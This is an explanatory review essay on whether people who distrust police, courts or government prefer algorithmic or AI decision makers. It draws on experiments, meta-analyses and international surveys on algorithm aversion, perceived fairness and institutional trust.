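# Does distrust of human institutions make people prefer machine decision makers?

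## What does it mean to prefer a machine because one distrusts people?

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, gave Americans a mock news story about a city where drivers keep running the red light at one junction and causing accidents. The city can station a police officer there or install a red-light camera. In *Humans or Machines*, an earlier outline of the experiment, the officer would be there 24 hours a day and the two options would cost the same, so respondents would have little basis for choosing except their view of who or what should catch offenders. Drivers who believe that the police pick on people of their race have an obvious reason to want the camera, but they also have a reason to be wary of it if the same police force will operate it.

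Machines already make or shape many decisions that officials used to make. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, mention systems that determine welfare eligibility, help courts predict who will reoffend, and help universities predict how applicants will perform. Whether people accept such systems depends partly on what they think of the humans who would otherwise decide. Psychologists have studied this through how people use forecasts and advice, and public administration scholars through how citizens see officials, but the two groups do not always mean the same thing by "prefer".

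### The vocabulary

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's decision or forecast over a machine's, even when the machine's is at least as good. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used it for a fairly narrow phenomenon. Participants and a statistical model forecast the same real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and the model was more accurate. People who had seen the model make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human.

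Later writers used the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected definitions from more than 20 papers and found that some scholars speak of aversion only when the machine is recognisably better, while others count any basic disapproval of it. Filiz and colleagues use the stricter definition. In their experiment, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human expert 60%, and success paid €4, so anyone who picked the expert gave up 40 cents on average.

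That strict test is hard to apply to a police force or a court, because respondents seldom see success rates and people disagree about what a correct decision would be. Someone who prefers a judge to an algorithm may well be making no mistake, so "aversion" is best read as the name of a preference. The same is true of the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer or rely more on the machine's judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) points out that unreflective appreciation has its own drawback, since people may defer to a recommendation that contradicts what they know.

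"Machine" is a broad word too. Dietvorst and colleagues count any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule as an algorithm. Gaozhao and Wright distinguish AI from automation that follows a fixed if-then rule, such as a red-light camera. A person could reasonably welcome the camera and still reject AI.

Institutional trust is the expectation that a body such as a police force, court, hospital or government will act competently and fairly. People can lack it for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. For example, a claimant may think the benefits office incompetent because their paperwork has gone missing twice. Group-based mistrust, by contrast, rests on how an institution has treated one's social group. A machine has to work better than the officials to win over someone who complains of incompetence, but someone who complains of bias against their group may be won over if the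 machine merely seems unable to tell one group from another.

Two further terms concern the decision rather than the body behind it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision maker has the right to decide and that people ought to accept its decisions. Procedural justice is how fair people think the process of reaching a decision is, including whether it is neutral, treats them with respect and gives them a chance to be heard. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a summary of Miller and Keiser's article, notes that a red-light camera applies the same computerised rules to everyone and removes the personal encounter with an officer. The camera therefore offers neutrality and spares drivers a possibly humiliating stop, but they have no officer to hear their explanation if, for example, they ran the light to let an ambulance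 pass.

### Choosing, rating and relying

Some studies make people choose between a human and a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose whether a model's estimates or a human's would determine a bonus of up to $10. A forced choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so someone who slightly prefers the officer counts the same as someone who loathes cameras.

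Other studies collect separate ratings of the human and the machine, which show how far apart the two are and whether a respondent thinks poorly of both. Miller and Keiser collected ratings on a five-point scale and then, according to Université Laval, reduced them to whether the camera or the police scored higher. A respondent's rating on one quality may not match their choice. Gaozhao and Wright's respondents chose officials over algorithms, yet rated the two as equally consistent and the algorithm as slightly more efficient, though the difference in efficiency was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They rated officials clearly higher only on the ability to apply equity.

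Psychologists often measure reliance instead. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. The resulting score is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In one of the experiments, everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, and only its stated source varied. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

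These measures can disagree because they compare the machine with different alternatives. A choice between an officer and a camera compares the machine with the officer, while an advice experiment compares it with the participant's own first opinion. People stay close to their first opinion whoever is advising them. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only 30–35% of the way towards advice. Low reliance on a machine may therefore reflect confidence in oneself more than dislike of machines.

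People can also prefer one kind of adviser without being more persuaded by its advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences had no effect on how much the advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

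The choice of measure has produced an apparent contradiction between two bodies of research. When participants forecast from a set of cues, learning the outcomes turned them away from algorithmic forecasts and towards human ones. When they forecast the next values in a time series, learning the outcomes turned them towards algorithmic forecasts. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the cue studies had measured choice and the time-series studies had measured advice-taking. When they ran a time-series experiment with a choice measure, the contradiction disappeared. The two measures do sometimes agree. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose their adviser, 39 of 52 picked the algorithm, consistent with the reliance scores.

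Police forces and courts make decisions and do not merely give advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people opted out more often when they would be delegating an action to an AI than when they would be seeking its advice on the same task. Experiments on advice may therefore make machines look more welcome than they would be as decision makers. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes and found a slight average aversion to AI. They consider such resistance "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

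### Vignettes and conjoint experiments

Most of the evidence on distrust comes from surveys that include an experiment. In a vignette experiment, people judge a short scenario in which one detail varies at random. For example, in the published version of Miller and Keiser's study, all 394 respondents read the same news story about the junction, shown beside a photograph of either two Black officers or two white officers. The photograph was assigned at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a systematic difference in their answers must come from the photograph.

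In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles that vary at random on several attributes at once, so researchers can estimate the effect of each attribute. Gaozhao and Wright asked 970 Americans to imagine that their welfare applications were under review and showed each of them three pairs of reviewers. Each profile stated whether the reviewer was a government agent or an algorithm, how many years of training it had, and, for humans, race and gender. Being a government agent rather than an algorithm raised a reviewer's chance of selection by about 10 percentage points. Having five or six years of training rather than less than one raised it by about 30 points. Both figures are averages over all respondents and all the other attributes, so they can hide a group with quite different preferences.

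Both designs share a weakness, which is that nobody actually receives a fine or loses a benefit.

### Substitution and carry-over

Distrust can affect the choice between human and machine in two ways. In substitution, distrust of human decision makers makes a machine relatively more appealing. In carry-over, distrust of an institution extends to the machines it builds, buys or runs. Both can happen in the same person, and the toy model below, which uses made-up numbers, helps to distinguish them.

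Suppose someone rates the officer and the camera from 0 to 10. Distrust of the police lowers the officer's rating by *d* and the camera's by *c* times *d*, where *c* is how strongly the distrust carries over to the camera. The camera then gains (1 − *c*)*d* relative to the officer. Let the officer start at 6, the camera start at 5, and *d* be 2.

| Strength of carry-over (*c*) | Officer | Camera | Result |
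|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust yet | 6 | 5 | Officer ahead by 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4.5 | Camera ahead by 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.5 | Officer ahead by 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Officer ahead by 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | Officer ahead by 2 |

With *c* at 0.75, distrust narrows the officer's lead over the camera but the person still prefers the officer, while with *c* at 0.25 the person prefers the camera. If *c* is 1, distrust makes no difference to the comparison. Above 1, it drives people away from the machine, as might happen if they see the camera as a tool that lets a bad police force reach more people. This person switches to the camera only if (1 − *c*)*d* is larger than the officer's initial lead, so with *c* at 0.75 distrust would have to exceed 4 points.

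The camera's own rating falls in every row where distrust is present, including the row where the camera rates higher than the officer. With *c* at 0.25, distrust would therefore lower a person's approval in a survey that asked only "Do you approve of red-light cameras?", but would make the same person choose the camera in a study that offered a choice between camera and officer.

The size of *c* has to be measured, and it probably differs between institutions. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that trust matters less when an automated system allocates vaccines than when people do, which implies a *c* below 1. The value is plausibly higher where people can see that an institution influences what the machine does. For example, someone chooses which junctions get red-light cameras, even if each camera treats every car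 alike. The news outlet ProPublica reports that Rochester, New York, ended its red-light camera programme in 2016 partly because motorists from low-income neighbourhoods received the most tickets, and that Miami ended its own in 2017 amid low-income residents' complaints about the burden of fines. Those residents may have distrusted the city or just objected to the fines.

The model also shows why a narrower gap, indifference and a preference for the machine are three different findings. Suppose 20% of people who trust the police choose the camera, compared with 40% of those who distrust them. Distrust has doubled support for the camera, but most distrustful people still want the officer, so a headline saying they "prefer machines" would be false.

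When Black respondents in Gaozhao and Wright's study had to choose between an algorithm and an official who was not Black, they showed no clear preference. This does not establish that they were indifferent, because an analysis of a subset of the data can miss a real difference. In the camera experiment, by contrast, a majority of the Black respondents who saw white officers preferred the camera.

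### Why a correlation is not enough

Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* describes a survey of 1,468 American adults in which 83% of those who disapproved of racial profiling supported traffic cameras, against 61% of the few who strongly approved of it. Distrust of the police could explain this gap, but political outlook could also produce both attitudes. So could living in a big city, where people may see more of the police and have more reason to fear speeding cars. The influence might run the other way, if people impressed by machines come to see human officials as slow and arbitrary. And some people give low marks to everything, which would make distrust of people seem to carry over to machines more than it does.

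The same researchers then ran an experiment in which some respondents, chosen at random, read a description of a camera programme as a way to reduce racial bias and limit encounters with the police. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition* reports that this description made the odds of supporting cameras 1.88 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.18, so the true effect could be small or large. Politics and place of residence cannot easily explain the result, because the description was randomly assigned. But the researchers did not randomise distrust, and no experimenter could randomly assign a lifetime of police stops.

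Miller and Keiser's study has the same limitation. Its photographs varied the race of the officers, but respondents already had their own history with the police. The case that distrust is the cause is stronger here, because the photographs changed Black respondents' answers and had no detectable effect on white respondents' answers, which is roughly what we would expect from group-based mistrust.

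## Do people in general prefer human or machine decision makers?

When a decision is serious and people know nothing about how well either option performs, most initially prefer a human to a machine. Distrust of human institutions would have to outweigh that preference for them to choose the machine. The preference is fairly weak, though, and a lower price or a sentence about the machine's data is enough to change many people's answers.

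### Aversion, appreciation and attempts to reconcile them

Psychologists reported distrust of algorithms as early as the 1950s. Later findings appear to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes, but in 2019, Logg and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice.

The two results are compatible. Logg's participants got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, so they never saw it fail. Most people who answer a survey about courts or policing are in the same position, although they may have read about failures in the news.

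Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the wider literature in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured preferences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when it seemed more capable than a human and the decision did not seem to need tailoring to the individual. Otherwise they favoured the human (*d* = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37).

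When AI seemed more capable but people thought the decision called for personal treatment, they still preferred humans, by 0.43 standard deviations after Qin and colleagues removed outliers. So someone who distrusts a judge's competence can still want a human judge to consider their particular case.

Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Appreciation was also stronger when separate groups of participants judged the human and the AI, and when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Most of the evidence on distrust comes from measures of attitudes, so it may somewhat overstate how welcome machines would be in practice.

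Zehnle and colleagues found a smaller average aversion in their own meta-analysis (*d* = −0.21), but it varied a lot between domains. It was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.19 in healthcare and −0.12 in operations and management. Aversion was largest in transport, at −0.80, though that estimate comes from only seven effect sizes. People seem more averse to machines in policing, courts and welfare than in medicine or management, so distrust of human institutions would need to have a larger effect there to make people prefer machines. However, the estimates for law and welfare come from only 28 and 15 effect sizes.

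Zehnle and colleagues also found that people showed aversion when the human alternative was an expert (−0.27) but not when it was a non-expert (0.01). If distrust leads someone to see an official as no better than a layperson, it could plausibly remove much of the human's advantage, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) asked 3,971 Americans to imagine waiting for one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee-shop gift card, get a bank loan, have to pay a traffic fine, or join a clinical trial of a promising treatment. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm to decide, described both options, and offered a chance to switch. In the end, 52.2% chose the algorithm.

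By contrast, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, put ten scenarios to nationally representative samples in six countries and found that a strong majority in every country preferred the human decision maker.

Much of this conflict comes from how Bambauer and Risch built their scenarios. The algorithm was sometimes faster than the human, or offered a better deal such as a lower fine. The human never had either advantage. The 52.2% is an average over all of these cases:

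| Algorithm's advantage over the human | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Faster | 47% |
| Better deal | 57% |
| Faster and better deal | 66% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, and 62% of respondents chose the human there. The share was 65% when respondents also didn't know either decision maker's error rate. So most of Bambauer and Risch's respondents also preferred humans unless the algorithm offered them an advantage.

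Kaiser and colleagues instead varied what people were told. A brief description of the human's expertise increased the majority for the human by 3 percentage points, a brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11, and both together reduced it by 8. People probably already assume that a doctor or judge has relevant experience, so hearing about it changes little, whereas many don't know what an algorithm bases its decisions on.

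The samples also differ. Bambauer and Risch recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and such workers may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. Still, more than twenty of those whom the survey software rejected for failing an attention check wrote to ask for a human to overrule it.

*Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) also offered a simple choice without any information about either option, and respondents divided about equally. Sunstein and Reisch called these findings "highly preliminary". Their later study with Kaiser found a larger majority for the human, a discrepancy that is harder to resolve. The later study used representative samples and mostly asked about serious risks, and either change could have produced the difference.

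### Task and stakes

The pooled evidence is weak that people accept algorithms for objective tasks, such as picking stocks, and reject them for subjective ones, such as recommending jokes, though researchers often say so. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found this pattern in 2019, but Zehnle and colleagues put aversion at −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate 93 decision contexts by how much logical reasoning and emotion they involved, and these ratings did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI.

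The evidence that people want a human more as the stakes rise is also mixed. Bambauer and Risch concluded that they do. The share of respondents choosing the algorithm was 56% for the gift card, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine. But it was 58% for the bank loan, which matters far more than a gift card, and a fine of about $250 is surely less serious than access to treatment for a disease. In a pilot study, respondents were no keener on a human for deciding criminal guilt than for a traffic offence.

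In the traffic scenario, respondents may have preferred a human because they hoped for leniency, more than because of the size of the fine. The driver had rolled through a stop sign, much as most drivers do, and was contesting the ticket. A judge might let that go, whereas a program that applies fixed variables might not. The scenarios also differed in that the loan and the clinical trial offered a benefit, while the traffic court could only impose or waive a penalty.

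### Accuracy, cost and fairness

People care a great deal about a decision maker's performance when they learn about it. When Bambauer and Risch described one option as having a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate option. Financial incentives weakened this preference. When the algorithm was error-prone and the human was accurate, 17% chose the algorithm if both offered the same deal, and 34% did if the algorithm offered a better one. The money was imaginary, so people may have been more willing to gamble than they would be in a real court.

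Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used a conjoint experiment to test which kinds of performance people care about. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision makers, who decided either which defendants to jail before trial or who got a bank loan. Depending on the respondent's group, a pair contained two humans, two algorithms or one of each. In the jail scenario, each decision maker's profile gave three figures: how many defendants committed a crime after being mistakenly released, how many white defendants were wrongly jailed, and how many minority defendants were wrongly jailed. Bansak and Paulson treated all three as measures of efficiency, and the gap between the two wrongful-jailing rates as a measure of unfairness.

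Each extra percentage point on these measures lowered the chance that respondents would choose a decision maker by the following amounts:

| Measure (jail scenario) | Fall in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Crime after mistaken release | 1.1 points |
| Minority defendants wrongly jailed | 0.8 points |
| White defendants wrongly jailed | 0.6 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 points |

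Respondents valued closing a 20-point racial gap about as much as cutting both wrongful-jailing rates by 3 points. Their priorities followed the same order for loans and were much the same for humans and algorithms. They had read that unequal error rates raise concerns about racial discrimination.

People may still care about race. The survey left respondents to work out the gap for themselves, so they may have overlooked it. They also gave more weight to errors against minority defendants than to errors against white ones, and this difference was particularly large among nonwhite respondents and Democrats.

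Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found a similar reluctance to give up accuracy for fairness. Their respondents compared a more accurate algorithm with one that reduced gaps between groups, and support for the second fell sharply as it became less accurate relative to the first. Promising fairness alone may therefore do little to win over the general public, although it could still matter to people who expect discrimination.

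### Experience and convention

In Kaiser and colleagues' study, prior experience with algorithms correlated most strongly with preferences. The usual preference for humans reversed among people with positive experiences after they read about the algorithm's data. But people who already like algorithms may use them more and remember them more favorably, so the experience may not have caused the preference.

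Another possibility is that people prefer whichever option is already normal. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,199 participants. In the first, participants read about a college that screened applications using either human admissions officers or an algorithm. They were told that the college had used this method for ten years, that 85% of comparable institutions did the same, and that the system depended on it. They then learned that either this conventional method or the alternative had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. The second experiment used the same design for loudspeaker quality control, where the method that failed missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

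The table shows how many participants still recommended the option that had made the mistakes.

| Scenario | Conventional option | Recommended the human after its errors | Recommended the algorithm after its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

Making the algorithm conventional removed the human's advantage in admissions and reversed it for loudspeakers. But participants still rated the algorithm's mistakes as more serious than identical human ones, though the difference in the admissions scenario shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 on a six-point scale.

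"Convention" covers several things here. Widespread use suggests that a method works, and replacing something a system depends on is disruptive, so sticking with the conventional option could be sensible. Bambauer and Risch's random assignment gives clearer evidence that people favor the status quo itself, because being assigned an algorithm gave respondents no information about its merits. When the deals and speed were equal, 48% of those assigned the algorithm kept it, while only 28% of those assigned a human switched to it.

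Human decision makers are still the norm in most courtrooms and police forces, so people may prefer them partly because they are familiar. If so, that preference would weaken if machines became routine. For the same reason, support for an existing red-light camera is not directly comparable to support for a proposed one.

### Do people dislike machines or think them worse?

Someone might prefer a human because they believe humans decide better, or because they dislike being judged by a machine however well it performs. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two with a model of a person who evaluates work by a human or an algorithm. In slightly simplified notation:

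human's advantage = *w* × (*H* − *A*) + *D*

*H* and *A* are the evaluator's prior beliefs about how able humans and algorithms are. *D* is how much more the evaluator dislikes work by algorithms than work by humans. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluator relies on those prior beliefs rather than on evidence about the work itself. Clearer evidence moves *w* towards 0, which weakens a preference based on beliefs but not one based on dislike.

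For example, suppose someone rates humans 2 points more able than algorithms and dislikes algorithms by 0.5 points. With vague evidence and *w* at 0.8, the human's advantage is 2.1 points. With clear evidence and *w* at 0.1, it falls to 0.7, and 0.5 of that comes from dislike.

In March 2025, Antoniou had 349 people in the UK judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, paying them 50p for each accurate judgment. Antoniou told some that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the label. Half the participants saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and the rest saw questions that required more judgment. If people thought chatbots were less able than economists, the chatbot label should have made them less likely to accept answers as correct, mainly on the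 questions that required more judgment.

Antoniou found no statistically significant aversion to machines on either judgment or mathematical questions. Participants' scores, calculated as answers judged correct minus answers judged incorrect, could range from −5 to +5. Scores for economists were 0.26 higher than for machines on the judgment questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones. But the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect, so it could easily have missed one.

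The task may also have been one in which aversion to machines is rare. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice when people had to decide whether to follow it, but no significant difference when they evaluated advice as bystanders. Antoniou's participants were bystanders, unlike defendants and benefit claimants.

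Bambauer and Risch's data also offer a rough test of whether people choose humans only because they expect algorithms to make more mistakes. Telling people that the error rates were equal barely changed their preference for humans, so expected mistakes probably don't fully explain it. Other things being equal, 65% chose the human when both error rates were unknown, 64% when both were high and 60% when both were low. Bansak and Paulson likewise found an average preference for humans after accounting for performance, though it varied considerably between respondents.

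The remainder may not be simple dislike, since people may doubt the stated error rates or value things an error rate leaves out, such as a chance to explain themselves. Trust can also differ from perceived competence. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* and found that people saw artificial agents as less competent than humans but trusted them about equally as partners.

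Information about accuracy can correct a belief that officials make more mistakes than machines, but it is less likely to reassure someone who expects officials to treat them with contempt.

### How far can older data speak for attitudes now?

The articles Qin and colleagues pooled all date from 2022 or earlier, and the newest in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis date from 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most participants had probably never used anything like it. Many were judging a forecasting formula or an imaginary computer program.

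In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion to AI fell from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those published from 2020 onwards. The later studies showed no aversion when researchers measured what people thought of AI, rather than how they felt about it or what they did. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI, using data on more than 119,000 people. Some of the decline could come from changes in the tasks researchers studied.

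Recent results are mixed. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 468 effect sizes and found that customers still respond less favourably, on average, when firms bring in AI agents. Kaiser and colleagues found strong majorities for humans in a study posted in February 2025. But in an experiment covered by Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how much they earned. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) also reports on a survey of more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public views of AI. However, trusting an AI that one chooses to use is different from accepting its power to impose a fine.

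The older experiments are probably still a reasonable guide to what influences people's preferences, since there is little reason to think people have stopped caring about accuracy, cost or what is normal. Their estimates of how many people prefer a human are less likely to hold today. An aversion to machines of 0.4 standard deviations measured in 2018 may well overstate the current aversion, by an amount that could differ between a bank and a criminal court.

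## Do people who distrust government want machines to decide instead?

More than a third of respondents in recent international surveys agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Distrust of politicians may explain this, but the evidence is fairly weak. The surveys show how many people like the idea, but not whether they are the same people who distrust government. The most relevant experiments test how AI affects trust in government, not how trust in government affects attitudes to AI.

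Corruption could make people favor machine decisions or distrust them too. Someone who has to bribe a clerk to get a building permit might well welcome a program that issues permits by fixed rules, since a program can't take bribes. But the officials who took the bribes would probably also choose the program, enter the data and handle the complaints. An applicant who knows these officials might expect to have to bribe them for one of those tasks instead.

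### Surveys about replacing politicians

IE University in Spain asked Europeans about AI and politicians in 2019 and reported the result in *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. NBC Washington covers a larger survey from 2021. The Collective Intelligence Project asks a related question in Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that each reach about 1,000 people. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the fourth round, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes the ninth.

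| Survey | Question (paraphrased) | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Would you prefer AI to make important decisions about running your country? | Eight European countries | One in four in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Should your country have fewer members of parliament and give their seats to an AI? | 2,769 people in 11 countries | 51% of Europeans and about 75% of Chinese respondents in favour; 60% of Americans opposed |
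| Global Dialogues, round 4 | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | 1,052 people in 68 countries | Nearly 38% agreed |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than elected representatives? | 1,103 people in 69 countries | 36.6% agreed |

The survey questions are too different to show a trend, although European support seems to have doubled between 2019 and 2021. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their MPs with robots. That 2021 question combined cutting the number of MPs with giving seats to an AI, so anyone who just wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. The 2019 question was about letting an AI make the important decisions about running a country, which would give it much more power than some of the seats in a parliament.

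The Global Dialogues question is milder still, because people can believe that AI could make better decisions without wanting it to have the power to make them. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, only 28% of participants agreed that AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. The share who agreed that AI could do better than government representatives was 37%, according to Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* therefore overstates the result when it describes the global public as "consistently" reporting this view.

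These totals also don't show whether distrust is related to the answers. Suppose half of the respondents distrust their representatives. If 50% of the distrustful half and 24% of the trusting half think AI would decide better, the total is 37%, and support for AI is about twice as high among the distrustful. But the total is also 37% if support is 37% in both halves.

Many respondents may want AI to advise them more than they want it to govern. In the ninth round, they strongly preferred AI to humans for help with understanding political issues and making their own choices. In a 2020 experiment, Starke and Lünich compared Germans' views of human and AI decision makers in public administration. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, participants saw AI as less legitimate overall and consistently rejected decisions by AI alone, but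 were more accepting when it supported human decision makers. Someone can think AI would do a better job than a politician they dislike and still believe it has no right to the job.

### Distrust of other people

Some of the clearest support for substitution comes from research on content moderation, in which online platforms decide which posts to take down. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) examined which users think machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and which think machines can't make nuanced judgments. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports the main result, that the less people trusted humans, the more they trusted AI to moderate content.

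This finding is stronger than substitution requires. In the toy model, distrust of an officer lowers the camera's rating or, if no distrust carries over, leaves it unchanged. Here distrust was associated with a higher rating for the machine, which would make *c* negative. But the finding is a correlation, and it concerns distrust of humans in general. A person can think strangers are careless or spiteful and still trust the civil service.

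A daily survey of Americans found the opposite correlation. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that respondents who said most people can be trusted supported further development of AI more strongly than those who said you can't be too careful, with average scores of 1.11 and 0.89. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.28).

The two results may differ because only one of the questions brings a human alternative to mind. Someone asked about AI moderators is likely to compare them with human moderators, so distrust of people is a reason to prefer the AI. The question about developing AI suggests no human alternative, and because companies and researchers do that work, distrust of people becomes a reason to oppose it.

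The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring, and its results fit this explanation. People who first thought about the limitations of human decision-making viewed AI more favourably, and people who first considered AI became more critical of human decision makers. So people asked about a machine can end up comparing it with a human if something has just reminded them of human decision makers.

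The same distinction explains part of the apparent conflict between substitution and carry-over. Surveys about replacing politicians compare machines with an unpopular human alternative. In *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), YouGov instead asked Americans about a chatbot that the federal government would run to answer questions about its services. As with the red-light camera, the same person could seem to show substitution in one survey and carry-over in the other.

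To measure both effects, researchers would need the same respondents to rate the officials, a machine that the officials run, and an identical machine that someone else runs. They could also randomly vary trust in the officials, for example by having half the respondents read about a bribery scandal. Without studies like these, the size of *c* for governments remains largely a guess.

### Does distrust spread to the government's machines?

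Distrust of AI companies does not fully carry over to their chatbots. Agnew reports that 36.9% of Global Dialogues respondents distrusted AI companies, while 15.5% distrusted AI chatbots. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that Americans who distrusted institutions did not necessarily oppose AI development. But people have more reason to care about who runs a tax authority's software, because they can't abandon it as they can a chatbot.

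*Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* surveyed 1,602 Germans about a real government task. They considered a decision to give either teachers or prisoners priority for the vaccine, and the decision maker was randomly either a human or an automated system. People who trusted automated systems more thought them a more viable way to allocate vaccines, but this is a correlation and almost true by definition. It provides little evidence on whether trust in the government matters.

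The experiment tested whether people are more willing to accept a decision they dislike when they trust the decision maker. Respondents saw a decision as less legitimate when it gave priority to the group they did not favour. Trust did not detectably reduce this effect, whether the decision maker was a human or a machine. The study therefore found no evidence that trust works differently for automated decisions.

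Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested the reverse relationship, which is how an institution's use of AI affects trust in it. They collected 18,758 responses between July 2020 and April 2021. Some respondents rated how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution, such as American hospitals, to do what is best for society. Others, chosen at random, answered the same question about American hospitals that use AI. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and Collins and Jones treated anything below 4 as distrust.

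| Institution | Trust with no tool mentioned | Trust when it uses AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.2 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.4 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.4 |
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.8 |

Mentioning AI reduced trust in every institution except the government, which people trusted least to begin with. Collins and Jones call this exception puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. If so, mentioning AI would pull each institution's rating towards people's rating of AI. An AI rating of about 3.3 points would fit the direction of all four changes, but it fits their sizes less well. Trust in police precincts fell about twice as much as trust in hospitals, although the two started at similar levels. People may have specific worries about police use of AI, such as facial recognition,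 which several states had already restricted.

Implicit bias training, which teaches staff to notice their unconscious prejudices, also reduced trust. Trust in the police fell 0.55 points when respondents read that the police used machine learning, and 0.51 points when they read that the police used bias training. For companies, bias training reduced trust slightly more than AI did. Respondents may therefore have been reacting partly to any new tool, or to a reminder of the problem it is supposed to solve. Collins and Jones paired government agencies only with AI, so it is unclear whether another tool would also have raised trust in government.

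The experiment doesn't measure carry-over directly, because respondents rated the people in charge, not the AI. The figures are also averages, so they can't show whether the respondents who most distrusted the government were the ones who welcomed its use of AI. They do show that using AI doesn't necessarily make a distrusted government look worse.

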